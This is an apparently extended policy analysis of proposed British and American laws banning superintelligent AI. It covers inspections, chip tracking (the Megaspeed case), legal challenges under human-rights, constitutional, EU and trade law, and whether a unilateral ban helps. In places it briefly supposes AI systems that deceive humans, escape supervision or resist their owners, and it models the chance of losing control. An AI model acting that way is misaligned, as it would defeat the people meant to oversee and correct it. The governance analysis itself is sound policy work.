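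Immunity doesn't make up for the money an AI researcher could lose by speaking out. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms. Under a ban, an employee's shares might become worthless if her report led to a conviction. Rewards could help offset such losses. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of penalties above $1 million, and had paid out more than $2 billion by 2024. The British tax authority began a similar scheme in 2025. A large reward might attract some false reports, but an inspector can check a tip about a named data centre fairly quickly.

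### Who would do the work

The draft gives nearly all these powers to the Home Secretary. Clause 31 allows her to delegate only the enforcement functions in Part 4, such as inspections and notices, to another public authority. The compute register is in Part 3, so the Home Office would have to run it or find another legal way to delegate it.

AISI is the obvious candidate to carry out inspections and tests, but it is a directorate of the science department and does not answer to the Home Secretary. In 2025, it said it had more than 100 technical staff. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million, and the October 2026 Budget promised it another £120 million. The same Budget gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Neither body currently has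 a right to enter a laboratory. In December, the Prime Minister's Office was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with testing.

Visiting companies would take few people. Suppose there were 30 large sites and 20 developers, and a team of five spent two weeks at each, twice a year. That is 1,000 person-weeks, or about 23 full-time inspectors. Testing would take much more, because every important model would need computing time and specialists in hacking, biology and persuasion. AISI already has many of these specialists, but they are busy with research and voluntary tests.

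Developers share unreleased models with AISI partly because it can't punish them, so they might cooperate less if it became the inspector. A separate inspectorate that could call on AISI's testers would protect the relationship better, though companies would soon realise the two were connected. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that speakers at an event in Parliament the day before Sobel introduced his bill wanted AISI to have a basis in statute. Funding inspections through a private member's bill would need government support, because only a minister can propose the Commons resolution that authorises significant new spending under such a bill.

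### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The term "challenge inspection" comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Any member state can ask the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to inspect any place in another member state. The state being inspected can't refuse. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

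The inspected country receives at least 12 hours' notice of the inspectors' arrival, and can then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the site. It can also cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms they see, provided it makes every reasonable effort to show that it is obeying the treaty. These delays are tolerable for chemicals because removing every trace of a production line takes a long time. AI inspections with such delays would be useless, so the British draft is right to require no notice.

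By 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state that requested one would have to reveal some of its intelligence and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. The target might also retaliate with its own accusation. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain asked the OPCW to help identify the poison but did not ask it to inspect laboratories in Russia. In Syria, which joined the treaty in 2013, the OPCW relied on special missions to investigate the government's declarations and later chemical attacks. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell, the OPCW estimated that Syria might have more than 100 undeclared sites.

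The treaty's routine inspections have a much better record. The OPCW has carried out thousands at chemical plants, and by July 2023 it had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. Its inspections seem to work well when members declare what they have, but poorly when they hide it. The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure this because no state has ever requested one.

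A home secretary would have fewer diplomatic reasons to hold back from ordering an inspection, since the companies would be in her own country. Competition officials already raid British offices without warning. But she might hesitate to send inspectors to a company that had just promised a £5 billion data centre, particularly if her only evidence was an anonymous email. Routine visits would be easier to order because they do not imply an accusation. They would also show inspectors what normal activity looks like at each site, which they would need to know to recognise anything unusual.

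### The Megaspeed case

The US government's attempt to keep advanced chips out of China is the largest practical test so far of tracking computing power. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business, imported about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, according to a Bloomberg review of trade records cited in NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. If a chip and its share of the server cost $35,000, the equipment would include about 130,000 chips, four-fifths of the number in the larger training run above.

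At 1.4 kilowatts each, those chips would need about 180 MW, so a company's story can be checked with very simple data. US officials seem to have done something similar. According to Tom's Hardware, they noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres could plausibly use. They could not tell from this alone where the rest had gone.

The authorities were slow to act on their suspicions about Megaspeed. They opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month (Qazinform, *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed*, 2026). The case passed from the Commerce Department to the Justice Department late that year. Commerce did not add Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which makes it very hard for them to buy American technology, until 23 November 2026. By then, press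 reports about Megaspeed's links to Nvidia's chief executive had caused a political scandal. Even if the investigation began on the last day of 2024, there was time for seven 90-day training runs before the listing.

It is still unclear whether any chips went to China illegally. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had happened. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged it before the listing. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that the listing would have almost no effect because Commerce had left out a provision on foreign-made goods, but Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that another rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made.

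Megaspeed may not have needed to move the chips. It reportedly rented much of its equipment to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, and US rules had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips located in other countries. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule to deal with this on 16 November. For years, then, Chinese companies could have used the chips from China while even a fully accurate register of locations showed nothing wrong, so a register for a ban has to record who uses the chips.

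Other cases suggest that Megaspeed was not unusual. Fortune (2026) reports that in March US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a server maker, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China. He has pleaded not guilty. A separate US Department of Justice investigation led to the seizure of more than $50 million in Nvidia equipment and cash. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, has said he worries that the smuggling his officials catch is "just the tip of the iceberg", as quoted by Senator Cotton's office.

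Under clause 12, British officials would have some advantages over the Americans. They could demand a designated supplier's customer records at any time, and could inspect a British site without asking another country. But the draft lets officials use information from the register only to enforce the ban, so an official who spotted signs of chip smuggling might not be able to tell the export control team. Parliament could allow that exchange without opening the register to every department.

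### Secret state programmes

A government that bans superintelligence might still try to build it in secret, perhaps because it believes an enemy is doing so. Clauses 11 and 16 of the draft therefore make Parts 2 and 3 bind the Crown, which includes ministries, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Without those clauses, the ban might not apply to these bodies. In 2017, in a case brought by a prisoner named Paul Black, the Supreme Court ruled that England's ban on smoking in enclosed public places did not cover state prisons, because Parliament had not made it bind the Crown.

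Part 4 of the draft, which covers inspections, notices and penalties, has no such clause. A court might decide that Parliament meant those powers to cover the Crown too, since a ban without enforcement would achieve little. But it could equally decide that Parliament left the clause out on purpose. The Ministry of Defence would then be breaking the law if it built a superintelligence, but inspectors would have no right to enter its laboratory.

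Adding the missing clause would solve only part of the problem, because the Home Secretary would have to send inspectors to a colleague's department or to MI5, which she is responsible for. She might also have approved the secret project herself. An independent inspector would be more credible, and Britain has a model in the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose security-cleared staff inspect how the intelligence agencies use surveillance. Parliament could give a similar office access to government computing sites and have it report to the Intelligence and Security Committee.

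The state's own computers are already powerful enough to need monitoring. Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of about the same speed as those in the first calculation above, and could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about 53 days if it did nothing else. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* commits £2 billion to expanding the country's computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Scientists share Isambard and use it openly, so secret work there is unlikely, but the register should still include it and its successors. A classified machine would need its own register that only the independent inspector could see.

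Whistleblowing is harder inside an intelligence agency. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for staff to disclose information about their work without authority, and the draft doesn't state whether its anonymous channel counts as authorised. It should, because an insider may be the only person who can expose a banned AI programme there.

The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then greatly expanded its work on them, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions but did not understand its scale until one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. A secret AI programme might need only a few hundred researchers, which would leave far fewer potential defectors. But it would also need chips and electricity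 in quantities that foreign intelligence services could look for, at least until more efficient methods allowed the programme to fit in an ordinary building.

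## Limits set by rights, constitutions and trade law

The first laboratory to receive a suspension notice or an inspector's visit would probably go to court, where the possible outcomes would depend on the country.

| Where | Who can challenge the ban | What happens if they win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK | A person or company it affects | The Act stays in force, but judges can declare that it breaches human rights and can cancel regulations and notices made under it |
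| US | A person or company it affects | Judges refuse to apply the unconstitutional part |
| EU member state | A person or company it affects, or the European Commission | National judges must set the national law aside |
| World Trade Organization (WTO) | Another government | That government may eventually retaliate with trade penalties |

### What British judges can do

The Human Rights Act 1998 brings most of the European Convention on Human Rights into UK law. Judges must interpret other Acts in line with the Convention as far as they can, even if this strains the wording. Where they can't, the senior courts may declare the Act in question incompatible, but it remains in force and Parliament decides whether to change it.

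In 2004 the House of Lords made such a declaration about a law that let the Home Secretary detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. Most of the judges accepted the government's view that there was a public emergency, but objected that the response was disproportionate and left equally dangerous British suspects free. Parliament replaced the law within months, but it ignored a 2007 declaration on prisoners' voting rights. Judges reviewing an AI ban would probably also defer to ministers about the threat and look more closely at whether each measure was a reasonable response to it.

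Regulations and notices are easier to challenge than the Act, because judges can usually cancel them. ControlAI's draft leaves much to both. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the Supreme Court cancelled an order that shut an Iranian bank out of British financial markets over alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The Treasury had neither justified singling out this bank nor heard from it first. A Home Secretary who suspended one laboratory and left similar rivals alone would have the same problem. The draft should require her to explain her choice and to hear the company before she issues a notice, or within a couple of days after it in urgent cases.

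### Property

The Convention protects the property of companies as well as people. Judges distinguish between taking property, which normally requires compensation, and controlling how its owner uses it, which often does not. After the Dunblane school shooting, Parliament banned most handguns in 1997 and the government paid owners roughly £90 million for them. A Liverpool gun dealer complained that the compensation did not cover his lost business. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaint in 2000, partly because income that a business has not yet earned is not property. A company that had hoped to profit from superintelligence would probably not be compensated for those lost profits either.

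Forfeiture after a conviction is also lawful in principle, but it must be proportionate. In *R v Waya* (2012), the Supreme Court read this requirement into a law that appeared to make confiscation automatic. Judges could read it into the draft's mandatory destruction of models and chips too. They would be most likely to do so for an innocent cloud company, since the European Court of Human Rights decided in *AGOSI v United Kingdom* (1986) that an innocent owner must have a reasonable chance to ask for its property back. Parliament could avoid this litigation by giving owners a hearing and letting the court spare general-purpose equipment.

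The emergency direction in clause 29 raises a harder question, because a company that has broken no rule could lose the use of its best model for months. The clause's safeguards will help the Home Secretary in court, but the draft has no compensation scheme. A company could argue that it is paying to protect everyone else. Ministers would reply that the model was dangerous and that they might hesitate to act if every direction cost the Treasury hundreds of millions of pounds. A scheme that covered wages and rent but not lost profits would partly answer the company's complaint without making the power too expensive to use.

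### A fair trial

The Convention gives everyone charged with a crime the right to be presumed innocent, but it allows some laws that make defendants prove certain facts. Clause 22 requires an employee accused of sharing in her employer's offence to "show" all three parts of her defence. In *R v Lambert* (2001), the House of Lords considered a similar defence under a drugs law with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The law appeared to make the defendant prove that he had no reason to suspect what was in his bag. Most of the judges thought he should only have to produce some evidence of this, which the prosecution would then have to disprove beyond reasonable doubt. A court would very likely read clause 22 the same way. Parliament should write this rule into clause 22 and into the presumption of risk in clause 8.

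The inspection powers could also force people to incriminate themselves. Under clause 25, an inspector can demand explanations, and anyone who refuses without a reasonable excuse could be jailed for up to two years. Clause 37 lets prosecutors use information from inspections. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the former head of the drinks company Guinness had an unfair trial because prosecutors relied on answers that government inspectors had forced him to give. Parliament later restricted the use of such answers under many other laws. The draft needs the same restriction, with an exception for people who lie to inspectors.

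Prosecutors might also have to drop a case if ministers refused to reveal the secret tests used in an inspection. It makes sense to hide the questions from the developer during the inspection, but in a criminal trial the defence must see the evidence against the accused. The draft could let defence experts with security clearance examine the tests in a secure room.

### Legal certainty and research

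A criminal law must be clear enough for people to know what it forbids, though they may need legal advice to understand it. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), a supermarket manager argued that the legal definition of a medicine was too vague to support his conviction for selling products reserved for pharmacists. He lost, partly because the European Court of Human Rights expects people in business to take care and get advice, and it would expect at least as much of an AI company.

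No lawyer could give reliable advice about clause 3, because it depends on how well secret state defences would hold up. Nobody has tested a definition like this in court. Judges might accept it for an obviously dangerous system and reject it for a borderline one. An advance ruling from government testers would mostly solve the problem if developers could not be prosecuted for relying on it.

Researchers would also rely on the right to freedom of expression in Article 10 of the Convention. The draft mentions Article 10 once, in its definition of the manipulation skill, which excludes cases where an AI system merely persuades someone to express a protected opinion. That exclusion doesn't protect a scientist who publishes a better training method, and prosecutors might call such publication facilitating the development of superintelligence.

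The UK government can restrict publication to protect national security if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords upheld a near-total ban on disclosures by former intelligence officers, largely because they could ask for permission to publish and challenge a refusal in court. University scientists have made no promise of secrecy, so judges would probably give them more protection. Parliament could state that teaching, discussing or publishing research is not an offence unless it reveals material on a short list, such as the weights of a banned system. The law could also let researchers who are unsure ask for a decision and appeal against it.

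### Vagueness in American law

Congress has the power to ban a national industry. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court even let it forbid patients to grow cannabis at home for their own medical use. But the Constitution limits how Congress can write such a ban. Judges will not enforce a criminal law so vague that ordinary people have to guess what it means or that police and prosecutors can decide for themselves whom it covers.

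The phrase in the US bill most likely to cause trouble is "could lead to", which is part of the bill's definition of a precursor characteristic, as quoted in Reason. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down as too vague a provision that imposed longer sentences on people with previous convictions for crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime, estimate how risky it was and decide how much risk was enough. A judge applying the bill would similarly have to estimate whether a trait might lead to a machine that nobody has built.

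The government has a good reply to the charge of vagueness. In *Johnson*, the Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that ask a jury to assess the risk of what a defendant actually did. Judges also tolerate more uncertainty in business rules than in other laws, because companies can hire experts and ask a regulator for guidance. The bill also lists six traits, some of which are fairly concrete. But *Reason* points out that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it, and recklessness is enough for a conviction.

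A court might well remove the open-ended phrase and keep the list. Congress could make that outcome more likely by adding a severability clause, stating that the rest of the law should stand if a court strikes down one part. Congress would do better to make the list complete, as the sponsors should for other reasons, and have the new department publish a test for each trait.

### Computer code as speech

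The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge freedom of speech, and in the 1990s two American academics used it to challenge export controls on encryption software. One of them, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The government treated such programs as munitions and told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him, 2–1, because programmers use source code to express ideas to each other and the licensing rules gave officials too much power to stop publication in advance. The court then agreed to rehear the case with more judges, which meant the ruling no longer counted as precedent. The government relaxed its rules before the larger panel could decide.

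Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online, which US export rules restricted. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It did not strike down the export rules, and it accepted that national security could outweigh the right to publish. Most judges would now agree that code a person writes can be speech. It is much less clear whether model weights are speech, because no person writes them and nobody can learn an idea by reading a list of a trillion numbers.

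Developers would argue that a ban restricts speech, because weights contain what a model has learned from human writing and people use models to write, learn and argue. They could compare federal approval before deployment to a censor approving books before they are printed. Blaze Media's *Overzealous AI regulation is a danger to free speech* (2026), an opinion article, objects on similar grounds to the GUARD Act, a Senate bill on chatbots with penalties of up to $100,000 per violation. It argues that design rules interfere with the "protected editorial decisions of developers". The objection is stronger against the GUARD Act, which restricts what a chatbot may encourage, than against a ban that applies regardless of what a system says.

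The government would answer that a training run is conduct rather than speech. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his military draft card in protest, because the government had a substantial reason, unrelated to his message, to protect the cards. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, but deferred to Congress's judgement about the danger of China collecting Americans' data.

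Under these precedents, courts would probably uphold a ban on training and running dangerous systems but strike down a ban on publishing papers about them, unless Congress drew that ban very narrowly. A ban based on the trait of deceiving humans would also be open to challenge, because the First Amendment protects many lies. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won a military medal. Congress could limit the trait to deception that helps a system commit crimes or escape supervision. It should also exempt published research and source code that people write to explain their ideas.

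### The hydrogen bomb article

The *Progressive* case of 1979 is the best precedent for a government that wants to suppress a dangerous idea. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from public documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government asked Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, to stop *The Progressive* from printing Morland's article.

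American judges almost never block publication in advance. In 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought this case was different because the Papers were mostly historical and because the Atomic Energy Act specifically allowed the government to seek an injunction. He recognised that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously damage its rights, but he blocked the article in March because a mistake against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

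In September, days after an appeals court heard the arguments, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter in which another amateur gave much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and Morland's article appeared that autumn. No higher court decided whether Warren was right, so his ruling has little weight as a precedent.

A government defending an AI ban could borrow his reasoning about unequal mistakes. The comparison is weaker for most AI research, because a paper that makes training 5 per cent more efficient is one of hundreds of small contributions and nobody could call the harm immediate. It is stronger for stolen model weights, which someone could use the same day. If Congress wants judges to block publication of stolen weights, it should expressly give them that power and name the material covered. Even then, an injunction would probably work only if it came before anyone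 else had a copy.

### Compensation and corporate dissolution in the US

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, but generally not when it bans something harmful. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer received no compensation after the state prohibited alcohol and made his brewery almost worthless. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down cedar trees that carried a disease of apple trees, without paying the owners what the cedars were worth.

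Developers would rely on *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court held that requiring raisin growers to hand over part of their crop to stabilise prices was a taking. That precedent fits a ban on superintelligence less well, because the government would want to get rid of the system rather than acquire it. A developer would have a stronger case if its model were already on sale and useful. Tom's Guide reports that the new AI department could order potentially dangerous systems to be disconnected, modified or made inoperative. If a court called such an order a taking, the government would normally owe the model's market value, which could be many times what it cost to train. Congress could limit the dispute by promising a fixed payment for models that were legal when built.

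Forfeiture must also bear some relation to the offence. In 1998 the Supreme Court stopped the government from keeping all of the $357,144 a man had tried to take out of the country without reporting it, because the penalty was grossly disproportionate. A company that lost all its intellectual property over a minor breach of the pause would cite that case. Congress could reserve full forfeiture for deliberate work on superintelligence.

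The corporate death penalty has precedents in state and federal law. Most American companies have state charters, which a state can ask a court to cancel for serious abuse. Reason's account of the bill refers to "federally chartered AI companies", which suggests that the federal government would also have charters it could cancel. It can already do this to national banks. Under a 1992 law, if a bank is convicted of money laundering, its regulator must hold a hearing on whether to end its charter. The regulator considers how much the directors knew, whether the bank cooperated, what it has done to prevent further offences, and how closure would affect local customers.

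Judges can still refuse to dissolve an organisation. In 2022 a New York judge rejected the state attorney general's attempt to dissolve the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, over alleged misuse of its money by senior staff. He thought she could address the wrongdoing by less drastic means, and he worried about the free speech of the group's millions of members. An AI company would argue that it too could replace its executives and carry on. Prosecutors would reply that this does not help if the whole business plan is illegal. Dissolution would be easier to defend if Congress copied the hearing and the list of factors from banking law. Congress must also avoid naming a company in the bill, because the Constitution forbids legislatures to punish particular people or organisations without a trial.

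Employees also have rights. According to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026), staff who do not make decisions could face a ten-year ban from the industry. US judges usually accept occupational bans that have a rational purpose, but each person would need a fair chance to contest the facts. Ten years is close to permanent exclusion in a field that changes this fast. A shorter ban would be easier to justify for people who did not know the work was illegal.

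### Could an EU country ban development alone?

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI in all member states. The original list of prohibited practices, which has applied since February 2025, includes harmful manipulation, social scoring, predicting crimes purely from someone's personality, building facial recognition databases by scraping the internet, and, with exceptions, recognising emotions at work or school. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The prohibitions cover selling, supplying and using certain systems, and do not stop anyone from developing more capable ones, including a superintelligence.

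If France banned superintelligence on its own, a laboratory in Paris would argue that the ban conflicts with the EU's AI Act, which harmonises the rules so that companies can work under one set. The Act's first recital, an introductory explanation, states that the Act prevents member states from restricting "the development, marketing and use of AI systems" unless it explicitly allows them to. EU law has a procedure for adding stricter national rules to harmonised ones, but France would need new scientific evidence about the environment or working conditions and a problem specific to France. It would struggle to show that the problem is specific to France, because superintelligence would threaten every member state.

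France's best answer is in Article 2 of the Act, which excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. A recital can't override that article. France can argue that if the Act doesn't regulate this stage, member states are free to do so. The laboratory would point out that developers must notify the Commission once they know that a model will exceed the compute threshold, which may be before they release it. France would still have to justify interfering with the freedom to run a business across borders, but the Court of Justice of the EU has allowed a member state to ban something that others accept. In *Omega* (2004), it let the German city of Bonn ban a laser game in which players pretended to kill each other.

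France could also cite the EU treaty, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. However, the Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that a government can't escape EU law simply by saying that a measure protects national security. The court does allow security to justify serious restrictions if they are proportionate.

No court has decided a case like this about AI. France would have a reasonable argument for a ban limited to development before release, but a weak one for banning the sale of a model that complied with the AI Act. It should therefore confine the offence to development and ask the other member states to deal with sales by adding superintelligence to the Act's list.

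Whatever it banned, France would have to notify the Commission of the draft law and then normally wait at least three months before adopting it. This requirement covers member states' draft technical rules, which include bans on making a product or providing a service. In *CIA Security* (1996), a case about Belgian burglar alarms, the Court of Justice ruled that national courts must not apply a technical rule if the government failed to notify the Commission of it, so a developer could escape punishment under a ban that France had not notified. A faster procedure exists for urgent threats to public safety, but the safest course is to notify the Commission early, even if the government's lawyers doubt that the requirement applies.

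### Trade law and the security exceptions

Other governments would have few grounds to challenge a ban on domestic development at the WTO, because its agreements are about trade. Blocking foreign AI services or chip exports would be easier to challenge. In 2005 Antigua won a case against the United States over its ban on online gambling. The WTO's appeal judges ruled that a complete ban amounted to a quota of zero, which broke an American commitment to open that market. They accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it also applied the ban to American companies offering bets on horse races. A government that blocked foreign superintelligence while letting a domestic laboratory build one would lose for a similar reason.

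Trade rules also allow measures necessary to protect human life. In 2001, France successfully used this exception to defend its ban on asbestos. The appeal judges said that each country can choose how much risk to accept, and may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. That would help a government defending an AI ban, because experts disagree widely about AI. But scientists had shown that asbestos causes cancer, whereas the government would have to rely mostly on forecasts and on incidents with weaker systems.

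The WTO agreements on goods and services have separate exceptions for security. They let a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including trade in nuclear materials or military supplies, and war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States argues that each government decides for itself whether an exception applies.

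In 2019 a WTO panel ruled on Ukraine's complaint that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Kazakhstan and other countries. The panel decided that it could check for itself whether there was an emergency in international relations, which it described as armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. It left Russia to define its own security interests, as long as Russia did so in good faith and its measures had a plausible connection to them. Russia won, because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly met the test. In 2022 other panels rejected American security arguments for tariffs on steel and aluminium, finding that worldwide overproduction of metal was not that kind of emergency.

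Formal recognition of superintelligence as a threat would only partly help a government defend a trade measure on security grounds. A motion or statutory finding that predates the measure is evidence that the government is acting in good faith, not just protecting its own companies. The further a situation is from war, the more clearly the government has to explain its security interest, and a detailed official assessment would do that well. But a parliamentary vote can't create an emergency in international relations. A private laboratory's experiment might be extremely dangerous without involving any tension between states. A panel could be more receptive after a major cross-border attack by AI agents, or if many governments had recognised the danger. In the Russian case, the panel noted that the UN General Assembly had recognised the conflict.

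Drafters should not depend on the security exception alone. They could apply the same rule to foreign and domestic systems, state that its purpose is to protect human life as well as national security, and publish the evidence before the restrictions start. Existing chip controls aimed at military users fit the exceptions better than controls on sales to allies would.

Enforcement of WTO rules is weak. The WTO's appeal body has lacked a quorum since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments, so a government that loses a case can leave it unresolved by filing an appeal that the body cannot hear. Britain and the EU could not do this to each other because both have joined a substitute appeal system. The trade agreements also allow measures that a country takes to meet its UN Charter obligations to maintain peace. A binding Security Council resolution against superintelligence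 would give a ban much firmer protection than any national law could, but any of the Council's five permanent members could veto it.

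## What a ban in one country can achieve

If a country bans superintelligence without a treaty or a Security Council resolution, developers elsewhere could still build it, and it could harm that country as much as any other. The country might lose an industry, and some of its influence over AI, without becoming any safer.

The main objection to both bills is that a ban in one country would not stop development in others. Daniel Castro, president of ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, says that China "will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does" (ITIF, 2026). He argues that a Chinese lead would damage the American economy and national security without removing the danger. He also considers many of the worst risks speculative and wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development.

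British politicians have made similar arguments. Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, covers a Lords debate in January on an international moratorium. Lord Markham, a Conservative, told peers that superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme and that whoever built it first would probably take everything. He feared that a "one-sided moratorium" would let North Korea or al-Qaeda build it first. Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, said it matters who builds the models, data and infrastructure, and that Britain's resilience depends on being competitive.

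Markham's argument is much weaker for al-Qaeda than for China. A terrorist group could not obtain or hide the chips and electricity for a frontier training run, and would be more likely to download an open model or steal a finished one. North Korea's skilled hackers might also steal one, and a ban would leave them fewer advanced models to steal.

### Whether anyone would win the race

Markham assumes that the winner would control what it had built, which supporters of the ban deny. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel argues that a superintelligence would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. Lord Browne, the former defence secretary, argues in his RUSI article that a superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, could resist its owners. If he is right, no state has an interest in building one or in anyone else building one.

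An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this disagreement. Suppose that without an American ban, the United States has an 80 per cent chance of building superintelligence first, China has a 10 per cent chance, and there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody builds it. Suppose that with a ban, China has a 60 per cent chance of building it and there is a 40 per cent chance that nobody does. Let *c* be the chance that whoever builds it loses control of it.

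The ban lowers the chance of an uncontrolled superintelligence from 90*c* to 60*c* per cent. It raises the chance of one under Chinese control from 10(1 − *c*) to 60(1 − *c*) per cent. If both outcomes are equally bad, the ban is worthwhile when 30*c* is greater than 50(1 − *c*), that is, when *c* is above 62.5 per cent. If losing control is ten times as bad as Chinese control, *c* need only be above about 14 per cent.

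This leaves out the benefits of a superintelligence that the United States controlled, which Castro would emphasise. If missing out on those benefits is as bad as Chinese control, the two figures rise to about 81 and 30 per cent. People who agree about China can therefore disagree about the ban, because they differ on how likely developers are to lose control and how much worse that would be than losing the race.

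### What supporters expect from a ban

Supporters think a national ban would make an international agreement easier to reach, even if it did not stop foreign developers. ControlAI and Browne both see a British ban as the first step towards such an agreement. They argue that a government can hardly ask others to give up something its own companies are trying to build.

The ban on biological weapons is a good precedent. Britain proposed a separate treaty on them in 1968 and presented a draft the following July. In November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced the weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, and the treaty opened for signature in April 1972. But Nixon gave up little, since his advisers saw limited military value in biological weapons when the United States had nuclear ones. The Soviet Union also signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme.

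Other arms control agreements came from bargaining. Lord Hunt, the Labour peer who opened the January debate, cited a nuclear treaty of the 1980s, presumably the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their medium-range missiles. NATO had begun deploying new missiles in Europe in 1983 while offering to remove them if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. A country that had already banned superintelligence could not offer to stop its own project in exchange for others stopping theirs. The United States could still use its AI chips as leverage, but Britain would have much less leverage.

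In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, relies on that American advantage to answer the question about China. He proposes a coalition of strong countries, starting with bilateral agreements, that would ban superintelligence at home and use "credible deterrence" and the West's hold over chips to prevent others from building it. He does not explain what the coalition would do if China refused to join. It could restrict chips, but sabotage or a military strike on a data centre could start a war.

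A domestic ban would also create a criminal law and a body of inspectors, which a treaty would need anyway. Treaties usually leave each member to pass its own criminal law, as Britain did for chemical weapons in 1996. A government with working inspectors could show others how to check a laboratory without leaking its secrets. Britain already has some of the contacts it would need to do this, because AISI coordinates a ten-member international network on testing advanced AI. The members Lloyd named include the United States, the EU and Kenya, but not China.

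Other countries might also copy the ban. Hunt reminded peers that in 1984 Baroness Warnock's committee recommended a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos in a laboratory, when scientists could keep one for only about two. Parliament adopted the limit in 1990, and by 2016 at least a dozen countries had it in their laws or guidelines. It spread easily partly because no scientist was close to breaking it. AI companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, and their investors expect them to succeed, so an AI ban would meet much more resistance.

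### The same ban in three countries

The direct effect of a ban depends on how much development it stops. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated each country's share of the computing power in a large set of AI supercomputers. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted notable AI models by country.

| | Share of AI supercomputing, March 2025 | Notable models in 2024 | Leading developers |
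| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | About 75% | 40 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI |
| China | About 15% | 15 | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI |
| United Kingdom | Part of the remaining 10% | Europe as a whole had 3 | Google DeepMind, which has an American owner |

These figures are more than a year old, and the supercomputer data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. Large data centres have opened since, and Chinese companies do not always disclose theirs. But the order of the three countries is not in doubt. In early 2025, xAI's Colossus supercomputer in Tennessee had about 200,000 chips, more than 35 times as many as Britain's Isambard-AI.

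An American ban would stop most of the world's leading developers. How long it would delay superintelligence depends on how far behind developers in other countries are. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Suppose American companies were two years from superintelligence when the ban began and Chinese companies were seven months behind them. If the Chinese companies continued at the same pace, superintelligence would arrive in 31 months instead of 24, a delay of seven months.

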